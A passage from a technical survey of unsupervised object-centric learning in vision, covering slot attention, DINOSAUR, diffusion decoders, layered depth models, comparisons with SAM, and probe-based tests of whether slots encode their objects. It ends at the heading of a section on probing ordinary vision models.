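| Measure | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Object colour gradient | abrupt brightness changes inside an object |
| Object shape concavity | dents and gaps in an object's outline |
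| Colour similarity between objects | objects with similar average colours |
| Shape variation between objects | bounding boxes of very different sizes or proportions |
| Background colour gradient | abrupt brightness changes inside the background |
| Colour similarity of background and objects | background colours that also occur in the objects |
| Background shape irregularity | irregular borders between background and objects |

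Shape concavity is 1 minus the object's area divided by the area of the smallest convex shape around it. A filled square scores 0, and a chair that covers 600 pixels of a 1,000-pixel convex outline scores 0.4. The colour similarity of two objects is

$$1-\frac{d}{255\sqrt3}$$

where $d$ is the distance between their average colours, with red, green and blue each running from 0 to 255. A red cube at (200, 30, 30) and a blue ball at (30, 30, 200) have a similarity of 0.46. For a brown dog at (120, 90, 60) on a brown sofa at (140, 100, 70), it is 0.94.

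Yang and Yang trained more than 200 models from scratch, using AIR, MONet, IODINE and slot attention, with Mask R-CNN, which is trained with labels, as a reference. The unsupervised models did very well on simple rendered datasets but could not find everyday objects in photographs. Experiments on simplified versions of the real datasets suggested that this failure was mainly due to the appearance and geometry of both objects and backgrounds. They concluded that the assumptions built into these models don't match real objects, and that future models need more explicit assumptions about what an object is.

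### Predicting features instead of pixels

The advance came from a different target for the decoder. DINOSAUR, the model in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), was the first unsupervised object-centric model to scale to COCO and Pascal VOC. Earlier ones had worked only on simulated images or needed motion or depth as extra information. In its common form, DINOSAUR works in three steps:

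1. A frozen DINO network turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patch vectors of 768 numbers each.
2. Slot attention groups these 196 vectors into a few slots, usually six for VOC and seven for COCO.
3. A decoder predicts all 196 vectors from the slots.

Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{ND}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|f_j-\hat f_j\|^2$$

where $f_j$ is DINO's vector for patch $j$, $\hat f_j$ is the decoder's prediction, $N$ is 196 and $D$ is 768. Only slot attention and the decoder have to learn anything.

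The new target, made of DINO features, contains 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the colour values in the photograph. But these features depend less on exact colours and more on what a patch shows, because DINO learned from unlabelled photographs to give similar descriptions to different crops and recolourings of the same picture.

An example with two-number features shows how this changes which split reduces the error most. Suppose patches of the striped cube have features (0.9, 0.1) or (0.8, 0.2), depending on their stripes, and patches of the floor have (0.1, 0.9). If one slot describes the whole cube by its average, (0.85, 0.15), the squared error is only 0.005 per patch, so splitting the cube between two slots would barely reduce it. If one slot describes equal areas of cube and floor by their average, the error is about 0.28 per patch, so a second slot is now best used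 to separate the cube from the floor.

In *MUFASA*, Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) compare DINOSAUR with pixel-based slot attention. DINOSAUR raises the mBOᵢ from 24.6 to 44.0 on VOC, from 17.2 to 31.6 on COCO, and from 26.2 to 42.4 on the rendered scenes of MOVi-C. Much of this gain comes from DINO, since Joy and colleagues obtained nearly the same masks from its features with a grouping step that needed no training. Features from other networks also work well. When Bock and colleagues trained DINOSAUR on VOC with features from MAE, a network that learned by filling in missing patches, the mBOᵢ was 44.4, and with DINOv2 features it was 43.1.

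DINOSAUR therefore doesn't refute Yang and Yang's negative result, which concerned models trained from scratch. They discuss DINOSAUR separately because pretrained networks can learn about objects from collections such as ImageNet. Although nobody outlined the objects in these photographs, most show a single main object, which the photographer placed in the middle of the frame.

The features also introduce two new weaknesses. The attention masks are coarse because each patch covers 16 × 16 pixels, and a small object may share its only patch with the background. DINO also gives similar features to objects of the same kind, so slot attention often puts several people into one slot. Bock and colleagues describe this as a general problem of object-centric models, including their own. This grouping helps explain why these models score higher on mBO_c than on mBOᵢ.

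### Stronger decoders and what their masks mean

DINOSAUR can use either of two decoders. The simpler one is a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It uses the softmax rule described earlier to combine the slots' predictions, but blends feature vectors at each patch instead of colours at each pixel. If a slot has a weight of 0.9 at a patch, its prediction makes up 90% of the blend there.

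DINOSAUR's other decoder is a transformer, following SLATE (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2022). SLATE compresses the image into a grid of discrete codes. A transformer then predicts the codes one at a time, each from the slots and the codes before it. DINOSAUR's transformer predicts feature vectors in the same way.

A transformer decoder does not produce a separate image layer for each slot. Its masks show how strongly each patch attends to each slot, not how much the slot contributes to the prediction. When the decoder predicts the hundredth patch of a photograph of a lawn, it already has the previous 99 patches of grass as input, so it can predict more grass with little information from any slot. The attention weights still add up to 1, so the mask can assign the patch to a slot that had little effect on the prediction.

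These masks nevertheless score better on COCO, where replacing DINOSAUR's MLP decoder with a transformer raises mBO_c from 30.9 to 39.7 and mBOᵢ from 27.7 to 31.6. The gain is larger for mBO_c, the class-level score. Bock and colleagues cite an earlier observation that MLP decoders separate individual objects better, while transformers give tighter outlines and cleaner backgrounds.

The decoder also affects what the slots contain. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* explains that a decoder with no access to the image except through the slots forces each slot to encode its object's position. Ouyang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the horizontal positions of objects from DINOSAUR's slots on COCO. Its predictions explained 62.9% of the variation in position with the MLP decoder and 55.4% with the transformer decoder.

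Some object-centric models use a diffusion model as the decoder. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Here, the slots guide each step. Several of these models use Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, which can already produce convincing images of cakes and surfers before it receives any slots.

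This knowledge can hide the fact that information is missing from the slots. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026), in *Slot-RAE*, show reconstructions by GLASS, a model built on Stable Diffusion, in which the contents of a cake have changed and a surfer has a different position and colour. They also report that such models rely heavily on classifier-free guidance, which runs the decoder with and without the slots and exaggerates the difference. Without it, the models make only partial use of the slots and otherwise generate whatever looks plausible. CODA, the model in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, uses extra slots and an additional loss to try to strengthen the connection between slots and image.

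Slot-RAE, Chapin and colleagues' own model, predicts DINOv3 features with a diffusion decoder trained from scratch, without captions. A separate frozen network turns the features into pixels for viewing. Slot-RAE's reconstructions of COCO images are closer to the originals than those of GLASS or CODA, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.93 decibels against 11.14 and 10.69. But the pictures look much more accurate than they are, as 13.93 decibels corresponds to a typical brightness error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

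Editing shows whether a mask covers everything its slot controls. *When Slots Compete* tested this on ClevrTex with SlotDiffusion, another diffusion-based model. Deleting an object's slot often left parts of the object in the picture, because other slots also contained them. After the paper's method merged overlapping slots, deletion removed the whole object in the examples shown. Mask mIoU rose from 57.2 to 64.5, although mBOᵢ fell slightly, from 61.5 to 60.5.

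### Results in 2026

The next table compares models on photographs. The models in the last four rows all use the same DINO network, with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and predict its features with a transformer decoder. SPOT adds the second round of training described earlier, and QASA is Ouyang and colleagues' method for choosing the number of slots.

| Model | VOC, mBOᵢ | VOC, mBO_c | COCO, mBOᵢ | COCO, mBO_c |
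|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention on pixels | 24.6 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| SLATE | 35.9 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 51.2 | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| SPOT | 48.1 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 51.3 | 59.8 | 34.8 | 45.5 |
| QASA | 49.7 | 57.9 | 36.7 | 45.5 |

MUFASA, by Bock and colleagues, extends existing models to use more of DINO's layers. DINO has twelve, and most methods group only the output of the last one. MUFASA runs slot attention separately on each of the last four layers, matches the resulting slots by the overlap of their masks, and combines each matched set with a small learned network. In one photograph, the tenth layer puts a dog and a person into the same slot, while later layers separate them but add stray patches of background. The combined mask avoids both errors. Averaging the matched slots instead gives an mBO_c of 55.6 on VOC, hardly better than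 SPOT alone, so the learned combination is needed.

SPOT with MUFASA leads on VOC, and QASA leads on individual objects in COCO. The remaining differences in procedure are small but not negligible. Bock and colleagues score both the slot-attention masks and the decoder masks and report the higher score, while Ouyang and colleagues always use the slot-attention masks. QASA also varies the number of slots from image to image, which should matter more in COCO's crowded scenes.

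Newer pretrained networks do not always improve segmentation. When Chapin and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with DINOv3 in a version of DINOSAUR that uses a transformer decoder, mBOᵢ rose from 43.2 to 45.2 on VOC but fell from 33.3 to 29.3 on COCO. They suspect that ordinary decoders predict the richer features poorly. Slot-RAE did improve with DINOv3, reaching 50.1 on VOC and 32.3 on COCO.

The highest-scoring models in Chapin and colleagues' comparison use Stable Diffusion. GLASS has an mBOᵢ of 58.9 on VOC and 40.6 on COCO, and CODA has 55.4 and 36.6. Chapin and colleagues call these models weakly supervised because Stable Diffusion was trained with captions, and GLASS also uses a caption-generating network for guidance. Stable-LSD, an earlier model that uses Stable Diffusion, scores only 32.1 and 25.9, so the image generator alone does not guarantee good masks.

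All these scores leave a lot of room for improvement. QASA's mBOᵢ of 36.7 on COCO means that the best mask for each object has an average IoU of about 0.37. Two masks of equal size with that IoU share just over half of their area. The best mBOᵢ on COCO in the table has risen by about five points since DINOSAUR.

### Regaining layers and depth

None of the models in the table infers complete masks or depth order. At each patch, the slots' weights sum to 1, as in the softmax rule for pixels, and the features the slots have to predict mainly describe what is visible there. If a cube hides part of a ball, the hidden part has no patch of its own. Earlier models such as GMIOO inferred complete shapes and depth order, but only in simple rendered scenes or flat images.

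*CObL* (Damaraju, Hazineh and Zickler, 2025) presents a model designed to recover ordered layers from photographs of objects on tables. The model runs seven copies of Stable Diffusion's denoising network at once, one for the background and up to six for objects. The copies' weights stay frozen, but trained connections let the copies exchange information. Each copy receives the photograph and an estimated depth map, and generates one complete object on a grey canvas.

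While its copies of Stable Diffusion remove noise, CObL repeatedly stacks the current layers from back to front and compares the result with the photograph. It then adjusts the layers to reduce the difference, while keeping each one close to what the original Stable Diffusion would generate. Earlier models used this reconstruction loss in training, but CObL applies it at inference.

Damaraju and colleagues trained CObL with labels, using rendered scenes for which they knew every complete layer and its place in the order. The rendering software supplied this information, so no human had to outline the objects. They arranged 3D models into 750 scenes and generated three sets of surfaces for each, then used 2,000 of the resulting 2,250 scenes for training and 250 for validation. CObL also depends on Stable Diffusion's captions, a pretrained depth network and a pretrained network for cutting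 out foreground objects.

For the test, Damaraju and colleagues took 100 photographs of two to six real objects. They placed the objects on the table one at a time, from the farthest to the nearest, and photographed each stage, so they had a picture of every object before the next one could cover it. The main scores come from the 60 photographs with two to four objects. LPIPS measures how different two images look to a trained network, and CLIP similarity measures how alike their content is:

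| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CObL | 0.094 | 0.935 |
| LaMa, which fills in marked regions | 0.113 | 0.914 |
| pix2gestalt, which completes one marked object | 0.128 | 0.889 |

Unlike CObL, the other methods received perfect masks showing what to complete. The figures for CObL and pix2gestalt are the best of four runs. CObL's average LPIPS over four runs is 0.122, slightly worse than LaMa's single result. CObL's visible masks have an ARI of 83.5%, also the best of four runs, compared with 66.3% for Mask2Former, a label-trained segmenter with no extra training on such scenes. The camera angle in the photographs is close to the one in CObL's training scenes, which probably helps CObL.

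These scores are weak evidence of correct depth order. Before computing LPIPS and CLIP similarity, Damaraju and colleagues rearrange the layers to match the true ones as closely as possible, because the order is ambiguous when objects don't overlap. The visible masks depend on the order, but only where objects overlap. Quality declines with more than four objects, apparently because the model has trouble separating them. The memory needed for all the copies also limits the number of layers.

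Depth can also help a method find objects without trying to complete them. *DADO* (Gonzalez, Talavera and Radeva, 2025) estimates a depth map with a pretrained network and makes a depth layer from each peak in the map's histogram. Neighbouring layers overlap slightly so that an object with some thickness does not fall between two layers. The method multiplies each layer by a map of where DINO's attention is strongest, keeps the high values, and draws boxes around the regions that remain.

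On the 2007 edition of VOC, DADO puts a box with an IoU above 0.5 on an object in 78.3% of the images. The ablation shows how much depth contributes:

| Version | Images with a correct box |
|---|---|
| DINO attention only | 61.6% |
| with the depth map | 69.6% |
| with separate depth layers | 72.7% |
| with overlapping layers | 78.3% |

Gonzalez and colleagues also weight attention and depth differently for each image, but introducing this added less than 0.1 points. This is because the formula, as printed, multiplies the two weights together, so they scale the entire map and the threshold scales with it.

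Placing one correct box per image is an easy goal. When methods are scored on finding all the objects, DADO's average precision is 6.2 out of 100, just below the 6.4 of MOST, an earlier method that uses only DINO features. DADO can separate overlapping cows at different distances but not a rider from a horse, because the rider and horse are at the same depth. It gets its depth map from a network already trained to estimate distance and doesn't infer depth from occlusion.

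### Do trained segmenters make the task obsolete?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that segmenters trained on labelled masks largely do what slot models were meant to do. Such a segmenter can outline each object, and an ordinary image encoder can then describe each cut-out separately. They tested two segmenters that outline objects of any kind, HQES (trained on 151,000 images) and Segment Anything (SAM, trained on 11 million).

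| Model | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR that also fine-tunes its encoder, had extra training on the MOVi datasets, while HQES and SAM did not. More recent slot models narrow the gap but do not close it. SPOT with merged slots reaches an mBOᵢ of 49.5 on MOVi-C and 41.4 on MOVi-E after training on those datasets, about 16 and 22 points below HQES.

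Rubinstein and colleagues then asked whether separating objects helps a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. Their test, OCCAM, cuts out every object, places each on a plain grey background, and classifies the one identified as the main object. On Waterbirds, where birds can appear in front of the wrong habitat, the image classifier CLIP is 83.6% accurate on its worst group of images. Worst-group accuracy rises to 96.0% with HQES masks and 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR masks.

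Those two results use the correct answer to choose the cut-out, which no real application could do. Rubinstein and colleagues present them as a way to measure the masks separately from the choice among them. When OCCAM instead chooses the cut-out that a group of classifiers labels with the most certainty, the figures fall to 86.8% and 83.8%. On ImageNet-9, another background test, this more realistic version with HQES masks scores 88.6%, lower than the 91.9% CLIP gets from the uncut images. The system therefore has to identify the relevant object as well as find the objects.

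The most direct objection is that HQES and SAM learned from masks, so their success does not show how objects can be learned without them. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that researchers do not have to do without labels, and that infants do not learn from still images alone either, since motion and depth help them separate objects. This is a good answer for someone who needs masks of everyday things, but it does not settle the scientific question of what can be learned from unlabelled images. Gonzalez and colleagues also defend unsupervised discovery as practical for unfamiliar objects and for fields without labelled data.

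Another reply concerns what happens after segmentation. OCCAM cuts out an object with a mask and then needs a second network to describe it. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) instead studies the representation of an object that forms inside the segmenter while it produces the mask. If that representation is good enough, a segmenter trained on labels could supply something closer to a slot than a mask alone.

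*EditCLEVR* (2026) evaluates the quality of an object's mask separately from the quality of its description. It makes controlled changes to rendered scenes and compares descriptions taken from inside DINOSAUR's masks, the masks of SAM 2 (a later version of SAM) and the true masks. An edited object counts only if its predicted mask overlaps the true one by at least 0.5 both before and after the change. In one test, at most 1.4% of cases fail this requirement, whichever predicted masks are used. In scenes this simple, both kinds of model can easily find the object, and it is harder to make its description change correctly.

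The comparison on MOVi also covers only masks of visible regions. Like DINOSAUR, HQES and SAM outline the part of the ball visible beside the cube. They do not predict the ball's hidden part or which object is in front.

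## Whether a slot holds what its mask shows

A segmenter such as SAM outlines the cube without describing it, while a slot model also produces a vector for every mask. When the mask fits the cube neatly, it is tempting to read the vector as a description of the cube and nothing else. That reading combines five claims, and each can fail while others hold:

| Claim | Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
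| The mask matches an object | Compare it with the true outline | The mask includes a strip of floor |
| The slot contains the object's properties | Predict them from the slot alone | The mask fits, but the slot gives the wrong size |
| The slot contains nothing about other objects | Try to predict the ball's colour from the cube's slot | The prediction succeeds |
| Changing the slot changes only its object | Delete, swap or edit the slot and compare the images | Deleting the cube changes the ball's colour |
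| The same division returns | Repeat with other random starting values | The cube is whole in one run and split in another |

### Two masks for one slot

Slot attention models have two masks for every slot. The attention mask shows which image features went into the slot, and the decoder mask shows where the slot's layer appears in the reconstructed image. The masks can differ because a few patches on a cube may be enough to determine its colour, size and position, and the decoder can then draw the whole cube. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports that attention often concentrates on small regions inside objects, while decoder masks come closer to the full outline.

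A clean attention mask also doesn't prove that only information about the cube went into the slot. In a vision transformer, patches exchange information before slot attention groups them, so a patch on the cube can already contain information about the ball.

Whether decoder masks or attention masks score better depends partly on the decoder. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* found that decoder masks were consistently better on COCO with DINOSAUR's transformer decoder. When Bock and colleagues replaced that decoder with the weaker MLP, the mBO_c of the decoder masks fell by 23.2%, to 30.5, and the mBO_c of the attention masks fell by 17.6%, to 31.4, which put the attention masks slightly ahead. They conclude that decoder masks do not reliably show how well slots correspond to objects. Attention masks also depend on the decoder, since their score fell too.

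The gap between attention masks and decoder masks can be much larger. On Pascal VOC, Joy and colleagues measured an FG-ARI of 0.499 for the attention masks of the slot attention variant that collapses to a few active slots, but 0.095 for the same models' decoder masks. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) uses a training loss that makes the two kinds of mask agree. In a model trained this way, their agreement is no longer independent evidence about the slot.

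Masks can also score well and still fit their objects poorly. On the rendered scenes of *EditCLEVR*, DINOSAUR's masks have an FG-ARI of 0.975 and cover 98% of each object on average, but their IoU with the true masks is only 0.098. A mask that covers a whole object with an IoU of 0.098 is about ten times as large as the object.

### Reading an object's properties from its slot

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested whether slots contain the properties of objects. They trained MONet, GENESIS, slot attention and SPACE on five rendered datasets, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They also trained 50 ordinary variational autoencoders, which describe the whole image with one vector. They froze the models and trained probes, small networks that predict properties such as colour, shape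 and position from a slot. They trained each probe on 10,000 images and tested it on at least 2,000 new ones.

The baseline was the best constant answer, such as always naming the most common colour. In most cases the probes predicted properties accurately, and on every dataset, models with a higher ARI over object pixels gave better predictions. The single-vector autoencoders usually did worse, although their vectors contained much of the same information in a less accessible form. Reading a property from a vector therefore doesn't show that the model has separated the objects.

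To score the predictions, Dittadi and colleagues had to pair slots with objects, and in their main results they chose the pairing with the smallest prediction error. A low error therefore shows that some slot describes the object, but not necessarily the slot whose mask covers it. They also paired slots with objects by mask, which directly tests whether a slot describes the object its mask shows, and found a broadly similar relation between ARI and prediction.

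Next, Dittadi and colleagues changed one object in each test image. They gave it a new colour or a texture taken from the print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to a dataset that had none. Segmentation usually held up, though some models did moderately worse when the texture changed. The probes' predictions hardly changed for the unaltered objects but were often much worse for the altered one. The test excluded colour whenever it had been altered, so this drop was in the remaining properties, such as size, shape and position.

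Retraining the probes on the altered images did not significantly improve their results. The slots themselves had apparently lost information, or stored it in a form that made it hard to recover, so a slot can have an accurate mask and still represent its object poorly.

### A test for leakage

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the slot with the cube's mask also contains information about the ball. The numbers here are invented. There are 1,000 test scenes, each with one cube and one ball, and the ball has one of four equally common colours, chosen independently of the cube. The researcher uses a probe to predict the ball's colour from the cube's slot. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, and usually between 22% and 28% of the time in a test of this size. To check that the test works, the researcher uses a second probe to predict the ball's colour from the ball's own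 slot.

| Accuracy from the cube's slot | Accuracy from the ball's slot | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 97% | The probe finds nothing about the ball's colour in the cube's slot |
| 60% | 97% | The cube's slot also contains information about the ball |
| 60% | 60% | Both slots contain part of the information, so the objects are not cleanly separated |
| 26% | 27% | The test is inconclusive, because the probe fails even on the ball's slot |

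The first result would not rule out a leak, since a more powerful probe might find one. Nor would 60% show that the decoder uses the leaked information. To test that, the researcher could replace the cube's slot with the one from a second scene, which has an identical cube but a ball of another colour. If the ball changes colour in the decoded image, the decoder uses the leaked information.

The baseline is higher when objects are related. If 70% of red cubes appear with blue balls, a slot that contains only "red cube" is enough to predict the ball's colour correctly in 70% of those scenes, so only accuracy above 70% would indicate a leak. This problem doesn't arise in the datasets of Dittadi and colleagues, where the properties of different objects are independent, but it does in photographs of cups on tables.

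*Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) measures how information about objects is spread over all the slots. It joins the slots into one vector, trains linear predictors of each object's coordinates, and calculates how much each slot contributes to each prediction. Compactness is high if one slot supplies the information about an object, and modularity is high if a slot supplies information about only one object. Both equal 1 minus the entropy of the contributions, which measures how evenly they are spread. With two slots and entropy scaled from 0 to 1, contributions of 90% and 10% give a compactness of 0.53, and an even split gives 0. However, if the cube's slot contains a copy of the ball's position, the predictor may use only the ball's slot, in which case these measures miss the copy.

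Another approach measures which pixels respond when a slot changes slightly. Brady and colleagues used this in their penalty on pixels that respond to several slots. Unlike a probe, it misses information in a slot about other objects if the decoder ignores that information. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also tested the penalty in training with five random seeds, and leaves the search for more robust penalties open.

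### Why training permits leaks

Blending can actively reward a leak. Suppose a pixel on the cube has brightness 0.6, and the weights there are 0.8 for the cube's layer and 0.2 for the ball's. If the ball's layer has brightness 0.2 at that pixel, the cube's layer must have brightness 0.7 to give the right total:

$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.6$$

If the ball is brighter and its layer has brightness 0.6, the cube's layer must also have brightness 0.6. The cube is the same in both images, but reproducing both exactly requires its layer to depend on the ball. With a mixture loss, the best brightness for the cube's layer is 0.6 in both images. With a weighted sum, training stops favouring this dependence only if the ball's weight falls to zero.

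Powerful decoders remove a different safeguard. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021), which introduced SLATE, explains this with an image of a white ball and a grey one. A decoder that draws each slot as a separate layer, computing each pixel from the slot and the pixel's coordinates, can only produce very simple patterns early in training. It can easily draw one ball per slot, because each layer then has a constant colour. To draw both balls from one slot, it would have to vary the colour within the layer. A more powerful decoder can do that easily, so training no longer favours slots that describe only one ball.

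The information that most often leaks into object slots is about the background. Yuan and colleagues point out that two early models without a background layer, RC and N-EM, store complete information about the background in every layer. Slot attention often spreads a uniform floor over all its slots, so a probe could probably recover the floor's colour from the cube's slot even when the decoder separates the cube and ball perfectly.

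### Editing an object and deleting a slot

The most direct way to test a description is to change one thing in the scene. *EditCLEVR* consists of 20,000 pairs of rendered scenes with three to six objects. In most pairs, one object changes colour, material, size or shape and everything else stays the same. In 2,000 test pairs, only random rendering details change, which shows how much a description drifts without an edit.

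The strict test uses probes to read the four attributes of every object before and after the edit. A model passes only if all the attributes are right afterwards and the intended change is the only one the probes report. The next table compares slots with averages of DINO features inside various masks. The first column of results shows how often the edited object's vector changed more than any other, and the others show how often the model passed the strict test:

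| Description of each object | Edited object changed most | Passed, linear probe | Passed, stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO features in true masks | 90.5% | 81.7% | 92.0% |
| DINOSAUR's slots | 79.9% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| DINO features in SAM 2's masks | 71.3% | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| DINO features in DINOSAUR's masks | 33.1% | 11.2% | 50.8% |
| Slot attention's slots, trained on pixels | 57.3% | 1.1% | 26.9% |

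DINOSAUR appears twice with the same masks but very different results. Its masks are far too large, so averaging the features inside them mixes the cube with its surroundings. The slots describe the cube much better than the masks suggest, whereas the usual worry is that a mask overstates what its slot contains.

The two lowest rows also show the least drift when nothing changes, so stability alone is a poor sign of quality. The test is also hard because a scene with five objects has 20 attributes. If errors were independent, a probe that reads each attribute correctly 95% of the time would get all 20 right in only 36% of scenes. Some of the failures are therefore small probe errors rather than edits that spread to the wrong object.

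*EditCLEVR* also swaps the colours that cubes and cylinders may have between training and testing. DINOSAUR's pass rate with the linear probe falls from 64.0% to 2.1%. The rate for DINO features in true masks also falls, from 81.7% to 13.5%, so better masks can't fix the problem. Pixel-trained slot attention still gives the right new value for the edited attribute in 86.3% of these cases, but it never passes the strict test. The probes were also trained on the old combinations of colour and shape, so they may be partly responsible.

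Other tests change the slot instead of the scene. In *When Slots Compete*, deleting a slot left parts of the object behind until the method merged overlapping slots. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) removes slots from a model that predicts whether objects in a video will touch. Removing the relevant object's slot changed the model's raw score by 0.677 on average, compared with 0.174 for an irrelevant object's slot and 0.089 for a random intervention. The prediction clearly depends on the right slot, but removing it also raised false alarms from 124 to 240 out of 421 cases without contact. The model rarely or never saw a missing slot in training, so the change in its output reflects both the lost information and its reaction to an unfamiliar input.

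### Position and appearance in one vector

In an ordinary slot, no single number stands for the cube's horizontal position. Moving the cube 10 pixels to the right requires finding a direction in the slot vector that changes position but not colour or shape, and there may be none that works for every cube. In the model of Anciukevičius and colleagues, position is a separate variable, so adding 10 to it places the same picture of the cube 10 pixels to the right, whatever the model has learned.

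Several video models, including iSEE, now also separate appearance from position. Paudel and colleagues describe another model from 2026, STAITUS, that splits each slot into appearance, position and scale and places the drawn object accordingly. Naming a group of numbers "appearance" does not keep position out of it, so iSEE also needed image features without position. A precise position also doesn't guarantee that a single object is there. Paudel and colleagues cite DDLP, a model that describes video with particles, in which two objects can share a particle and a large object can be spread over several.

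### Turning slots into readable concepts

In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer and colleagues (2024) try to turn the contents of slots into symbols that people can inspect. They start with SysBinder, a version of slot attention that divides each slot into blocks and encourages each block to describe one kind of property. After training, they cluster each block's values across many images and label every cluster, such as H5 for the fifth cluster in block H. To describe a new object, the method replaces each block's value with the label of the closest stored example. This reduces 2,048 numbers per object to at most 16 labels.

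No one tells the method what the labels mean. A person can look at examples of H5, compare them with examples of H1, or replace one block in a slot and decode the image to see what changes. The next table shows how accurately a classifier identifies the properties of CLEVR objects from the original numbers and from the labels, averaged over three runs:

| Objects with known properties for training | Original numbers | Concept labels |
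|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| 20 | 79.1% | 88.6% |

The labels lose little information and are easier to learn from when examples are few. Stammer and colleagues also built Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. With ten example pictures per digit, a solver using the concept labels completed about 50% of the puzzles, compared with about 61% for a slot attention model trained on the true properties. The solver completed none when it used SysBinder's own discrete codes. A single misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable, so a solver that reads each picture correctly 97.7% of the time would complete only half of the puzzles with 30 pictures.

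People can also merge two labels that mean the same thing or delete a bad one. Simulated human corrections substantially increased the number of puzzles solved. Corrections from GPT-4 helped when there were few examples but hurt when there were more, because GPT-4 described objects inconsistently and removed or merged too many concepts.

The labels are readable, but they don't match human concepts one to one. Stammer and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels and inspected its rule for a class of large grey cubes. The rule used five labels. One meant "large", and the other four all included grey, although one of them also covered red. Replacing one of those blocks might therefore leave much of the grey in place. The rule had no label for "cube", so the person inspecting it read it as "a large gray object". Finding this out required a person to look at the examples behind each label.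 All of these results are for CLEVR scenes, and the method depends on good slots.

### Another random start

Different starting values can put the cube in a different slot, which is harmless. A change in how the image is divided matters more, and average scores can hide it. For example, if one run splits a square cube face into left and right halves and the next splits it into top and bottom halves, the best overlap is 0.5 both times, but the two divisions agree no better than chance. Computing the ARI between the two runs tests for such changes directly, without using the true masks.

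Published figures mostly describe how much scores vary between training runs. On VOC, the standard deviation of mBOᵢ over several runs is 1.9 points for DINOSAUR and 0.1 for SPOT with MUFASA. These figures don't show whether two trained models divide the same photograph in the same way.

*Masked Multi-Query Slot Attention for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) treats sensitivity to the random seed as a known problem and runs several sets of slot queries in parallel to average out its effect. Learning fixed starting slots would remove the randomness within a trained model, but *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) found that random starts group objects better than learned ones when there are too many slots. However, Bock and colleagues needed learned starting slots to keep DINOSAUR's training from collapsing when it used MAE or DINOv2 features.

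### What the architecture guarantees

Some properties in these tests hold before a model has seen any images. In an untrained slot attention model, the masks add up to 1 at every pixel and the decoder draws each slot separately. Changing the cube's slot therefore cannot change the colours or raw mask values in the ball's layer, but it can change how much of the ball appears in the image. If the raw mask values for cube, ball and floor at a pixel are 2, 1 and 0, deleting the cube raises the ball's weight there from 0.245 to 0.731. A transformer decoder that reads all the slots together does not keep even the layers separate.

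When an edit to one slot leaves the other layers unchanged, the result may not be evidence of anything the model has learned. Running the same test on an untrained copy would show how much of this separation comes from the architecture. An interpreter can say that a given layer comes from a given slot for every image, including images unlike the training data, but the architecture does not ensure that the layer shows a particular object, such as a cube.

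Whether the slot describes a cube depends on training, and this has been tested only for some properties and kinds of images. Dittadi and colleagues showed how easily the description can fail for a single object with a new texture. The identifiability theorems would give a stronger guarantee, but ordinary images with occlusion do not meet their conditions. When a model uses pretrained features, much of its success may come from the pretraining. Joy and colleagues' results suggest this for DINO, because their grouping step was untrained.

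The two kinds of structure are easy to confuse in a depth variable, for example. The architecture guarantees that this variable determines which of two overlapping objects covers the other. When the objects do not overlap, the loss does not directly constrain the variable, so you cannot tell from its value alone which object is nearer.

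## Object and depth structure inside ordinary vision models

Networks such as DINO and CLIP represent every patch of an image with a vector at each layer. They have no slots, object masks or compositing step, and nothing in their design separates one object from another. They may still learn to separate objects, and the success of slot models trained on DINO's features suggests that DINO does.

### What a probe can show

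To test this, researchers use labels to train probes on the vectors from one layer, much as Dittadi and colleagues did with slots. As with slots, a probe can succeed even if later layers don't use the information, and it can fail because it is too simple to extract information that is present.

Even a successful probe needs a baseline. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes to predict how far away each patch is in photographs of rooms, using vectors from a vision transformer that had only learned to classify images. The best probes were off by 0.875 metres on average, compared with about 1.07 metres for a copy of the network with random weights. Only the difference of about 0.2 metres is evidence of learning. Sanghavi attributes much of the random network's success to position, because the input includes each patch's position and lower patches tend to be nearer in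 such photographs.

Testing whether a network uses depth information requires changing that information and measuring the effect on the network's output. Sanghavi removed the one direction in the vectors that the depth probe relies on, and the probe's error rose by 49% to 165%. But the probe would get worse without that direction whether or not the rest of the network uses it. A change in how the network classifies images would have been better evidence.

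### A probe for "same object"

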